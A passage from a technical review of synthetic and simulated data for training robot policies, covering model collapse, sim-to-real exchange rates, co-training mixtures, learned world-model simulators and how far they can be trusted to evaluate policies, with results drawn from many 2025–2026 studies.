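If generated clips improve a model, a developer may be tempted to let the improved model generate the next batch, and so on. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose variety and accuracy, a process called *model collapse*. Simple statistics shows one cause. A model that estimates the spread of some quantity from n examples, by averaging their squared distances from their own mean, gets on average:

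$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the true variance and the hat marks the estimate. With 50 examples, the estimate is 2% too small on average. If the next model learns from 50 samples of the first, it loses another 2%, and after 34 rounds about half the variance is gone. For a robot, the quantity might be the angle from which it approaches a mug. Clips showing unusual angles would gradually disappear, and the policy would fail when a task required one.

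The best evidence in robotics comes from *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests world action models on seven simulated tasks missing from their robot training data. In each round, the world action model generates 2,800 attempts. A vision-language model selects attempts that appear to complete the task, and an inverse dynamics model checks that the actions in each attempt match the video. The world action model trains on the attempts that pass both checks, mixed with its original robot data, and then generates the next batch. The world action model never executes an action during this process.

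The table shows the success of Cosmos 3 over four rounds, with 1,400 trials for each figure.

| Generated attempts used in training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest round only | 26.9% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| From all rounds so far | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |

When trained on only the latest attempts, the model peaked in the second round and then got worse, as the theory of collapse would predict. Keeping the earlier attempts prevented a lasting decline. Even the declining version finished with twice its original success rate, so it lost much less than it had initially gained. On a real Franka arm, the version that kept all its attempts improved from 6 to 23 successes in 30 trials on three tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

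Checking also raised success in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, from 43.7% after four rounds when they selected attempts by appearance alone to 68.0% when they also checked the actions. Replaying the attempts in a simulator of the task gave 72.7%. The small difference between checking the actions and using the simulator is encouraging for tasks that nobody can simulate.

The inverse dynamics model learned from the same 43 tasks as Cosmos 3's robot training, so those recordings gave it no facts about the world that Cosmos 3 lacked. It helped by sorting good attempts from bad ones. The large gain therefore suggests that Cosmos 3 already had much of the knowledge it needed for the new tasks but used that knowledge unreliably, and that training on its own best attempts made it more consistent.

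Four rounds are too few to rule out a slower decline, and the experiment did not include a version trained on everything it generated. It does show that selection has limits. The same procedure raised DreamZero's average from 28.5% to 46.4%, but after four rounds DreamZero could stack three blocks only 2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suspect its generated attempts contained too little useful behaviour for the checks to find.

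## How much real data can synthetic data replace?

In Grounded-Dreamer's tests, one checked clip was worth nearly as much as one real demonstration. Other projects have needed eight, 20 or more simulated demonstrations to match a real one, and some simulated data has made robots worse. An *exchange rate* puts such results on a common scale. If P(r, s) is the success rate of a policy trained on r real and s synthetic demonstrations, then:

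$$P(r + \Delta r,\ 0) = P(r,\ s), \qquad k = \frac{s}{\Delta r}$$

- Δr is the number of extra real demonstrations that would have raised success by as much as the synthetic ones did.
- k is the exchange rate, the number of synthetic demonstrations it takes to replace one real one.

Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time when trained on 50 real demonstrations, and 60% of the time when 1,000 simulated ones are added. If 100 real demonstrations alone would also have given 60%, the 1,000 simulated demonstrations replaced 50 real ones, so k, the number of simulated demonstrations that replace one real one, is 20.

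To calculate k, a team has to collect the real data it hoped to replace, and few teams do. In *DreamFAR* (2026), a policy learned to put three bags of chips into a basket. Adding 75 demonstrations recorded inside a learned simulator to 75 real ones nearly doubled its success rate, to 63%. Without a policy trained on 150 real demonstrations for comparison, we can't tell whether a simulated demonstration was more or less useful than a real one.

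The rate also depends on how well the robot performs with real data alone, whether the synthetic data shows the right behaviour, and how the developer mixes the two. If the real demonstrations already produce near-perfect success, no amount of synthetic data can add much.

### A robot arm and a humanoid

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much simulated data helps when nobody has matched the simulator closely to reality. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each of three kitchen tasks with a Franka arm, and 20 for each of three tabletop tasks with a GR1 humanoid.

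The researchers used two kinds of simulated data. A *digital cousin* recreates the real task with the same robot, the same goal and the same categories of objects and furniture, but doesn't copy the particular mug or cabinet. The second kind, which they call *prior data*, came from simulated tasks that they or other developers had designed independently of the real ones. It consisted of 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

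| Task | Real data only | With digital cousins | With prior data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Arm, counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm, closing a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, moving a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid, shelving a milk carton | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid, pouring out a ball | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
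| Average | 45% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

The averages in the table are calculated from the six task scores; the paper gives an average of 76.8% for prior data. Its headline gain of 38% is a rise of 38 percentage points, from 45% to 83%. Much of that gain comes from the cabinet door, which the robot attempted only ten times per policy. Without the door, the average gain is 27 points. The humanoid's scores include half credit for picking up the object.

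On the arm, digital cousins saved robot time but not much human effort. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator, twice as many as on the real robot, and a program multiplied them into 10,000. On the humanoid, ten recordings per task were enough to generate 1,000.

Two more tests put upper limits on the exchange rate, k. In one, the humanoid had to pass a cube from its left hand to its right by way of the table. It succeeded 15% of the time with 50 real demonstrations, 30% with 100, and 50% with 50 real and 1,000 simulated ones. The simulated demonstrations therefore helped more than 50 extra real ones did, so k was below 20. If success had kept rising by 15 points for every 50 real demonstrations, k would have been about nine. For the cabinet door, 100 real demonstrations gave 80% success, less than the 100% reached with the 10,000 simulated ones, so k was below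 200. It may have been much lower, because the policy may have needed far fewer than 10,000 simulated demonstrations to reach 100%.

The team also tried a larger set of real data, training the humanoid on four pick-and-place tasks with 200 real demonstrations and then testing it on unfamiliar objects. It scored 31% with real data alone, 71% with 4,000 demonstrations from digital cousins added, 69% with 10,000 from prior data added, and 76% with both. Real data plus the 4,000 digital-cousin demonstrations beat real data alone at every size the team tested, from 40 to 400 real demonstrations.

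The scores at 200 real demonstrations give a rough exchange rate, k, but it depends on how much each doubling of the real data would have raised the score. If each doubling had added 15 points, reaching 71% with real data alone would have taken about 1,300 demonstrations, and k would be about four. If each doubling had added 30 points, it would have taken about 500, and k would be about 13.

### The mixture can matter more than the amount

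In co-training, a developer chooses how often the policy sees each kind of data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

- ℒ is the error that training reduces, and the two terms on the right are the errors on simulated and real demonstrations.
- α is the share of training examples drawn from simulation.

For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, Maddukuri and colleagues got the best results with an α of 99%, which gave 95% success. An even split did worse, and success fell to as low as 60% when they raised α to 99.5% and 99.9%. Raising α from 99% to 99.5% halves the policy's exposure to real data. At 99%, each real demonstration comes up about half as often as each simulated one, and at 99.5% about a quarter as often.

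Extra data can hurt performance if the mixture is badly chosen. With 20 simulated demonstrations instead of 1,000, the cup policy succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 65% using real data alone, probably because it spent nearly all its training on those 20 recordings. Success rose to 73% with 100 simulated demonstrations, 85% with 200 and 88% with 500. The result was worse on the cube task when the team co-trained on prior data that contained only one-armed movements. The humanoid tried to do the task with one arm and almost never succeeded.

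The order of training may also matter. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded 75% of the time when it trained first on simulation and human video and then on 80 real recordings, and 55% of the time when it trained on all three at once with the same total computation. Each method had only 20 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Developers know even less about which simulated demonstrations to keep, a question *TUCO* (2026) calls unaddressed for this kind of co-training.

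### Where the gains flatten

Some of the best replacement rates come from synthetic data made to match a particular workplace. In *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 1,600 simulated demonstrations matched 200 real ones on four tasks when the simulator was well aligned with the real set-up, which is fewer than eight for each real one. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write programs for a simulated robot and a video model to turn the results into realistic footage. Policies trained on these demonstrations performed nearly as well as those trained on an equal number of real ones.

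Needing many simulated demonstrations to replace one real one need not matter if the simulated ones are cheap. Tian and colleagues put the cost of a simulated demonstration below 0.3 cents, so eight cost less than 2.4 cents and a thousand cost less than three dollars. After paying to set up the simulation, a developer can afford to replace each real demonstration with many simulated ones, provided that more data keeps helping.

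Russ Tedrake's group at MIT found that adding more simulated data eventually stops improving performance. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in detail, in which a robot guided by two cameras pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. A planning program supplied up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations for the tests on the real robot.

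With 10 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture of real and simulated data raised that to 14. With 50, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials on real data alone, so co-training could not improve the result. Interpolating linearly between the real-only results at 50 and 150 suggests that 2,000 simulated demonstrations replaced 80 to 90 real ones, or a k of roughly 22 to 25. The true figure could be quite different, because each policy had only 20 trials and the team picked the best of several mixtures.

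To run more trials, the team replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics, lighting and demonstrations. Success rose as they increased the data from the first simulator from 100 to 4,000 demonstrations, then levelled off. When they added data from the second simulator as a stand-in for real data, success levelled off at a higher level.

Wei and colleagues suggest that simulation fills gaps in the real data. They compared a policy's actions on the real robot with its training examples. Most of the actions resembled the real demonstrations, even though the training data contained ten times as many simulated ones. The policy seemed to rely on simulation mainly when the block was in a position that the real demonstrations had missed. Once simulation has covered those positions, more simulated data adds little, and the policy still has to learn from real data how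 the real block slides.

### Telling simulation and reality apart

To draw on simulation only where it needs to, a policy must be able to distinguish simulation from reality. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from a policy's internal signals, whether an image was real or simulated. The classifiers were right every time with signals from near the input, and 74–93% of the time with signals from just before the output. The policies had kept the distinction because it helped them choose actions.

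The team then removed the visual differences between the two simulators. This reduced success when the physics still differed, but giving the policy a label that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics also matched, removing the visual differences helped. More realistic images can therefore make a policy worse if they hide a difference in friction that requires a different push.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain this with a formula for how much the real demonstrations influence an action. It applies to policies that start from random actions and remove the noise step by step:

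$$\hat{w} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}}{w\,p_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}}$$

- w is the share of training examples that are real, so it equals 1 − α.
- p_real and p_sim measure how well the real and simulated demonstrations fit the action under consideration and the current situation, as the network represents it.
- ŵ is the resulting influence of the real demonstrations.

Suppose 10% of the training examples are real. If the network represents simulated scenes as completely unlike real ones, p_sim is close to zero, ŵ is close to 100%, and the policy learns nothing from simulation. If it represents them identically, p_real and p_sim can be equal. The real demonstrations then have only 10% of the influence, and the robot often acts as if it were in the simulator. If the real demonstrations fit ten times as well as the simulated ones, they have 53% of the influence. Lei and colleagues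 call this middle case *structured representation alignment*. The network's representation captures what a real and a simulated mug have in common but still distinguishes between them.

In a small artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 from another source, changes in alignment explained about half of the variation in error, and changes in the mixing ratio explained about a fifth. Those shares depend on the range of settings the team chose. On robots, the two effects are harder to separate because changing the ratio also changes how the network represents the scenes.

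Experiments with simulated robots support both parts of the explanation. Closer alignment between the two kinds of scene usually went with higher success, and deliberately reducing it lowered average success from 52% to 47%. But when the scenes looked alike and differed only in physics, closer alignment could go with lower success.

Lei and colleagues built a method that labels each example as real or simulated and trains the rest of the representation to look the same for both. They tested it on a real robot with three tasks, including hanging up a mug, using 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. Across three mixing ratios, the robot succeeded in 54% of 270 trials with this method, compared with 39% with ordinary co-training. When trained on real data alone, it succeeded in 28% of 90 trials. The paper reports higher averages for the new method and co-training, 70% and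 51%, because it uses the best ratio for each task.

These results qualify Levine's warning that large models will learn one behaviour for simulation and another for reality. Separate behaviours are useful when the physics differs, as long as the policy still transfers what simulation and reality have in common.

### Practising in the simulator

A simulator can supply demonstrations, and a policy can also practise in it. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) first co-trained two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on 20 to 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. The models then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with a second term in the training objective that penalised them for departing from the real demonstrations.

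| Model | Real data only | Ordinary co-training | Co-training and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The paper's gains of 24% and 20% are percentage points over ordinary co-training, and the gains over real data alone are 55 and 39 points. Most of π0.5's benefit from practice came from opening a drawer, where success rose from 10% to 65%, measured over 20 trials. For picking and placing, ordinary co-training did slightly worse than real data alone (69% against 72%), while practice raised success to 81%. The same simulator's exchange rate can therefore be negative or good, depending on how a developer uses it. Practice also makes k hard to define, because the policy learns from millions of simulated steps instead of a countable set of demonstrations.

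π0.5 still needed real demonstrations. Without them at either stage, it picked and placed successfully only 6.3% of the time. MolmoBot managed the same kind of task with no real robot data, but its simulated environments were far more varied than those of Shi and colleagues, whose most heavily randomized version had only 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds. A few dozen real demonstrations may partly make up for less variety in simulation.

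### Synthetic data in pretraining

Synthetic data can also replace real data in pretraining, before a policy learns a particular task. Tian and colleagues pretrained a model with π0's architecture only on their 7,433 hours of simulated data, then fine-tuned it and the official π0 on the same tasks. The two performed about equally well, although the official model was pretrained on Physical Intelligence's private collection of more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

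That suggests an hour of synthetic data can replace about an hour of real data. However, 49 of the 58 test tasks took place in simulation, where a model pretrained on simulated images has an advantage. The comparison also never combined the two datasets, so it doesn't show how much simulated data would help a company that already has the real data.

*RynnWorld-Latent* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic data as an addition to real data rather than a replacement. Its video world model, developed at Alibaba, converts videos of people into videos of robots. An image editor replaces the person's hands with a robot's in the first frame, and the world model continues the video with the original motion. Separate software converts the person's movements into robot commands. The team trained π0 and π0.5 on the roughly 800 hours of synthetic data that remained after filtering, then fine-tuned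 them on real demonstrations.

Across four real tasks with 35 trials each, average success rose from 61% to 80% for π0.5 and from 59% to 68% for π0. Zhao and colleagues say that these comparisons don't separate the effect of the synthetic data's quality from the effects of its quantity or the additional training. A policy trained for just as long on existing robot data might also have improved.

They also had operators steer a robot inside the world model to create synthetic demonstrations. π0.5 averaged 43% when it learned the tasks only from these demonstrations, 61% with real ones and 74% with both. Even the synthetic-only result depended on real data, because the world model had learned from real recordings of the two robots.

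### A shift or a steeper slope

An exchange rate measured with 50 real demonstrations is a poor guide for a company with a million, which needs to know how the benefit of synthetic data changes as real data grows. If a policy's error follows a power law, as Generalist found for GEN-0, plotting error against the amount of data on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Synthetic data could be worth a fixed number of real demonstrations, so the lines with and without it would merge as real data accumulates. It could also shift the line by a constant factor or make it steeper.

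The table shows how many real demonstrations a developer would still need in each case to match a policy trained on real data alone. The effect sizes are illustrative.

| Effect of the synthetic data | To match 1,000 real demonstrations | To match 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 200 real demonstrations | 800 | 999,800 |
| Worth three times as much real data | 333 | 333,333 |
| Exponent rises from 0.30 to 0.36 | 316 | 100,000 |

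The last two effects would be almost impossible to tell apart with 1,000 demonstrations, but with a million, one reduces the number that must be collected by two-thirds and the other by nine-tenths.

The best evidence for a constant shift comes from the block-pushing study with two simulators. Wei and colleagues measured the squared error of the policy's predicted actions and fitted:

$$E \propto S^{-0.285}\, R^{-0.587}$$

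- S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator.
- R is the number from the second simulator, which stands in for reality.

Increasing the simulated data tenfold multiplies the error by 0.52, whatever the value of R. Increasing R about threefold has the same effect. By the same formula, one more real demonstration is worth about 2.06 × S/R simulated ones. If a developer has 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the next real one is worth about 410 simulated ones when the developer has 10 real ones, and 27 when the developer has 150. These figures are for the next real demonstration only, whereas k is an average over a whole batch.

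The exponent for simulated data was similar at each amount of target data, as it must be if the shift is constant. But R ranged only from 10 to 150, and the error appeared to level off slightly when S was large. The formula also describes error in predicted actions rather than success, which levelled off more clearly.

DreamGen's results in its simulated kitchen fit the same pattern. Adding 10,000 generated videos per task improved the policy as much as having 1.6 times as many benchmark demonstrations, whether it started with 30 per task or 100. The videos therefore replaced more demonstrations when the policy started with more, about 19 per task in the first case and 63 in the second. These estimates come from interpolating between DreamGen's scores on a logarithmic scale. However, some of the benefit may come from the demonstrations used to train the video model.

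A proper test would train policies on every combination of several amounts of real and synthetic data, including no synthetic data. The amounts of real data would have to span at least three powers of ten, and the developer would have to find the best mixture for each combination. The results could then be plotted as performance against the amount of real data, with one line for each amount of synthetic data. Parallel lines would indicate a constant shift, and lines that spread apart would indicate a steeper slope.

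Such a test also has to control for the amount of training. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) warns that an apparent limit may only mean the policy trained too briefly on the larger datasets, and proposes keeping the number of passes through the data constant. *Ego2Robot* (2026) instead gives every mixture the same total number of training examples, about 19.2 million frames. That prevents a policy from improving just because it trained for longer, as may have happened with RynnWorld-Latent. A careful developer would report results under both controls.

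Measuring success on real robots would take the most effort. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from an 85% one takes about 900 trials per policy, while most of these studies used between 10 and 60 per task. Prediction error on real recordings not used in training takes much less effort to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to success.

Hardly any evidence comes from the scale at which the largest developers now work. Maddukuri and colleagues' biggest test used 400 real demonstrations, which would total ten hours if each lasted a minute and a half. GEN-1's pretraining data is 50,000 times larger. Generalist has published a curve for real data but none with synthetic data added. Synthetic data would make no noticeable difference to a collection as large as GEN-1's if it is worth a fixed number of demonstrations, but if it multiplies the effective amount of real data by a constant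 factor of even 1.6, it would save a company with 500,000 hours from recording another 300,000.

A single curve could also hide gains in situations missing from the real data. Maddukuri and colleagues withheld every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots there. With digital cousins, success rose from 43% to 100% on the humanoid and from 11% to 28% on the arm. Even a million hours of recordings will lack some objects, rooms and mishaps, so the experiment should include a separate score for those cases.

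## Can robots be trained and tested inside a learned simulator?

A *learned simulator* is a world model that responds to a policy's actions step by step, so the policy can act inside it as it would in a physics simulator, without anyone writing equations for contact. DreamGen's video model instead generates a whole clip from an image and an instruction, so if the robot misses a cup in the clip, no policy can correct the mistake. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes two main uses for learned simulators, training policies by reinforcement learning and testing them. People can also steer a virtual robot inside a learned simulator to record demonstrations, as they did for DreamFAR and RynnWorld-Latent.

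### One turn of the loop

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned simulator for testing policies. Each test starts with images three cameras took at the beginning of an attempt on a real robot. The policy receives these images, the joint readings and an instruction, and returns a short series of joint movements. An ordinary program calculates where those movements would take the gripper. The world model receives the gripper's path and the recent frames, and generates the next four frames from all three cameras. It never receives the instruction, so it can't simply show the outcome the policy is supposed to achieve. The policy then receives the newest frame and returns its next actions, and the loop continues for 30 simulated seconds.

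The program also produces the joint readings by adding up the policy's commands, assuming the arm carries them out. If the gripper pressed on a table, the readings would show it moving as though the table weren't there.

DreamZero regularly replaces its predicted frames with real ones, but a learned simulator has only its own output to build on, so its errors compound. In simplified form:

$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_T = \delta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

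- e_t is the error after t steps, such as the distance between where a mug appears in the simulator and where it would really be. It starts at zero.
- δ is the new error that each step adds.
- L is the factor by which each step enlarges or shrinks the existing error. If L is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to Tδ.

Suppose each step adds a tenth of a millimetre of new error and the simulation runs for 100 steps, roughly as many as in one of RoboWorld's tests. If L is 1, the mug ends up 10 millimetres out of place. L might be 0.95 when the mug slides down into a bowl whatever its path, and the error then stays at about 2 millimetres. L might be 1.05 when a finger pushes the mug off-centre and each push turns it further, and the error then reaches about 260 millimetres.

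*DeltaWorld* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this drift to models missing slight movements of objects. Most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so a model can miss these movements and still predict the picture well. The DeltaWorld simulator predicts only the change between frames, and its training gives extra weight to the places where the robot touches something.

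Another remedy is to train the model on its own imperfect frames, since it will have to work from them later. This can teach it to ignore the robot's actions. If the cup has drifted two centimetres in the generated frames, the recorded action should now miss it, but the model is still trained to predict the successful grasp in the recording. Jeon and colleagues found that models trained this way made plausible videos but followed actions less well. Their method trains the model on slightly imperfect frames that it has partly cleaned up itself, and mixes in real frames to preserve the link between action and result.

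Most robot recordings show skilled operators succeeding, but a policy in training knocks things over and grasps at the air. It soon reaches situations that the simulator's training data doesn't cover. The simulator's predictions there are unreliable, so training may reward behaviour that succeeds only because a prediction was wrong.

Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose 20 policies all succeed 50% of the time on a real robot, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by ten percentage points in either direction. The policy that scores best in the simulator will appear to succeed about 69% of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that reducing a simulator's average error doesn't solve this problem, because optimization favors the cases where the simulator overestimates success.

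### Why testing is part of the data problem

Distinguishing an 80% success rate from an 85% one takes about 900 trials per policy. At two minutes per trial, including the time to put the objects back, that is about 30 hours of robot time for one task, and a general-purpose policy has to handle hundreds. Developers need such comparisons to decide which recordings to collect and how much synthetic data to mix in. If they cannot use a simulator to determine which of two policies is better, they cannot reliably use it to improve a policy either, because reinforcement learning compares attempts and reinforces the better ones.

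Researchers usually judge a simulator by testing several policies both in it and on real robots, then calculating the *Pearson correlation* between the two sets of success rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \;\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

- x_i is the real success rate of policy i, and y_i is its success rate in the simulator.
- The bars mark averages over all the policies.

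The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. *Spearman correlation*, a measure of rank agreement, applies the same formula to the policies' positions in each ranking instead of their success rates. Neither measure checks whether the success rates themselves are right, as an invented example shows:

| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
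|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Policy 3 | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Policy 4 | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Rank agreement | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average error | | 25 points | 10 points |

Simulator A is perfect by both measures and is the better choice for picking the best policy from a group, but a company using it that required 80% reliability would wrongly approve policy 3. Simulator B gives more accurate success rates but would lead a developer to prefer policy 1 to policy 2.

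A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ widely. Almost any simulator can distinguish a policy that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, but developers often need to compare two versions of the same policy.

### RoboWorld and the Veo simulator

Jeon and colleagues trained their simulator on DROID's 350 hours of real recordings. They compared its results with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which multiple laboratories test policies on real robots using DROID's arm and cameras. They ran eight openly available policies from RoboArena's starting images, making 4,186 simulated attempts, or about 520 per policy. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's and a rank agreement of 0.970. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't give the number of real trials behind the RoboArena scores.

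GPT-4o scored the simulated attempts from 0 to 5. Pass-or-fail scoring would have counted an attempt as the policy's failure whenever the simulator made an object vanish, so the scale gives partial credit for what the robot achieved before the simulation went wrong. With pass-or-fail scoring, the Pearson correlation was 0.901 and the rank agreement was 0.922. The team compared these methods on the same eight policies, so the best figures may be slightly too high.

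The result resembles simulator A. On roughly 100 attempts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. The ranking stayed the same despite the inflated scores, but the scores are not reliable estimates of real success rates.

RoboWorld's pictures usually remain stable until the robot touches something. Objects may then disintegrate or change shape. A policy gets three points if that happens on contact and four if it happens later, so it can get most of the points by reaching the right object. In one example, a weaker policy chose the wrong object both in the simulator and on the real robot, while π0.5 succeeded in both. The simulator can evidently distinguish policies that differ in this way. The published results give less reason to trust it to compare two policies that both find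 a plug but differ in how well they insert it.

The team also edited the starting images to place the robot in spacecraft, mines and operating rooms. The scores in these settings still correlated at 0.970 with RoboArena's. But RoboArena ran its real trials in ordinary surroundings, so the correlation shows that the scores hardly depended on the scenery, not that they would be accurate in a real mine.

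Google DeepMind built a similar system from its video generator, Veo. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of the company's Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, both in familiar scenes and in scenes edited to include new objects or backgrounds. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour. A simulator is useful for this even if its success rates are wrong, because a person can review each dangerous-looking attempt without anyone getting hurt.

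*GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the simulators it used for comparison often overestimated policies' success. It also warns that a simulator can reproduce a recorded attempt accurately and still evaluate policies poorly. In a replay, the actions come from the recording, so they suit the real scene. A policy chooses its actions from the simulator's output, so one wrong frame can lead to a different action and then to a scene that no recording contains.

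### Learning from a robot's mistakes

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that learned simulators predict success too often because they are trained on demonstrations, which contain few failures. They address this by letting a robot play. From an image of the table, a vision-language model generates a task, such as putting the carrot in the bowl, and π0.5 attempts it. The vision-language model varies the wording of its instructions because unusual wording often leads π0.5 to behave unusually. If an object gets too close to the edge of the table, the next task is to bring it back. The robot can work for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight.

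The team collected 30 hours of play with three sets of objects (a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel) and used it to fine-tune a simulator already trained on DROID. For comparison, the team fine-tuned another copy on six hours of human demonstrations. The simulators were scored on how different their predicted frames looked from the real ones. Six hours of play improved on the demonstrations by only about 2% for successful attempts, but by 13% for attempts in which an object slipped and 18% for missed grasps. The most common error of the simulators trained on human data was showing a success that had not happened.

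To test how well the simulator evaluates policies, Yin and colleagues trained 18 policies of varying quality and gave each 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.877. PlayWorld's test depended more on fine control than RoboWorld's, and each real success rate was itself uncertain, so the lower correlation doesn't show that PlayWorld evaluates policies less accurately. A policy that succeeds half the time will typically score 11 percentage points too high or too low in 20 trials, so even a perfect simulator would have had a correlation below 1.

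The team then used the simulator for reinforcement learning on two tasks, taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. It started with policies trained on five to ten demonstrations. These policies normally produce actions from random starting points. The team left the policies unchanged and trained a small network to choose better starting points. The reward at each step was the increase in a separate network's estimate of progress. Practice in the simulator improved success on the real robot by up to 65%, over 20 trials for each version, and the robot learned to recover from situations that the demonstrations had not shown.

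Practice in the simulator trained on demonstrations helped less and became unstable. The policy learned to exploit cases where the simulator showed a failure as a success, and its real success rate eventually fell. Long training in PlayWorld's own simulator could also harm a policy, so Yin and colleagues recommend checking progress on a real robot and stopping early. But some policies that had partly learned to exploit a simulator's errors still worked well in reality, perhaps because the situations where the exploits worked never arose there.

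PlayWorld reduces the human labour needed to build a simulator, but it needs a policy good enough to play, and a laboratory with a new kind of robot may not have one comparable to π0.5. The thirty hours of play also covered only a few objects on one table.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a simulator's accuracy affects how much a policy learns. The project gave identical policies the same amount of practice in two learned simulators, Ctrl-World and its own WorldSync, which follows actions more closely. On four real-robot tasks, each with 200 to 500 demonstrations, the policies trained in WorldSync had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those trained in Ctrl-World. In box packing, WorldSync raised success from 40% to 60%, while Ctrl-World left it at 40%. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so the difference on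 any one task could be luck, but the policies trained in WorldSync did better on all four.

Learned simulators may also have an advantage over some conventional ones. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that policies trained by reinforcement learning performed better on a real robot when they were trained in a learned simulator than when they were trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built one. However, SIMPLER's developers designed it for testing policies, so the result is only weak evidence about how learned simulators compare with hand-built ones as varied as MolmoBot's.

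### Changing the scene

A learned simulator can also help a developer record demonstrations in places where the robot has never been. *GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one meant to work in unfamiliar scenes after training on a single tidy table. Most learned simulators receive actions as lists of numbers and must predict where the arm will appear in the picture. GeniWorld instead uses a three-dimensional model of the robot to draw the moving arm from the camera's viewpoint. Its world model then fills in everything else, so it mainly has to predict how objects respond. In a test on scenes unlike the training data, GeniWorld's prediction error was 0.144 when actions were drawn and 0.366 when they were given as numbers.

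To create new demonstrations, the team used an image editor to move or replace objects, add clutter or change the surroundings in a photograph of the tabletop. People then steered the virtual robot through the altered scene at about eight frames a second, or the team replayed actions from earlier recordings. The team made 65 demonstrations per task with objects in new positions and 65 with other changes, then trained π0 on these and 25 real demonstrations. The table gives average success on four real tasks, including folding a towel and placing a mug. Each figure except the averages comes from 80 trials.

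| Test conditions | 25 real demonstrations | With new positions added | With other changes also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the real demonstrations | 72.5% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| Objects in new positions | 37.5% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Extra objects on the table | 33.8% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Unfamiliar versions of the objects | 30.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Different lighting | 30.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
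| Average | 40.8% | 51.0% | 69.0% |

The overall rise from 40.8% to 69.0% includes the unaltered scene, where the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In the four altered conditions, the success rate doubled from 33% to 66%. The synthetic demonstrations helped most when they contained the same kind of change the robot later faced. For example, demonstrations with new positions did little to help a robot facing clutter.

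Gu and colleagues did not train a policy on 155 real demonstrations, so these results don't show how much synthetic data it takes to match a given amount of real data. Editing the backgrounds of the 25 real recordings without a simulator might have produced some of the gain, but they didn't try it. The paper doesn't separately state how much real data they used to train the simulator. People still had to steer the robot for any new movement, so the method mainly saved robot time and the work of rearranging real rooms.

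### Training only on simulated experience

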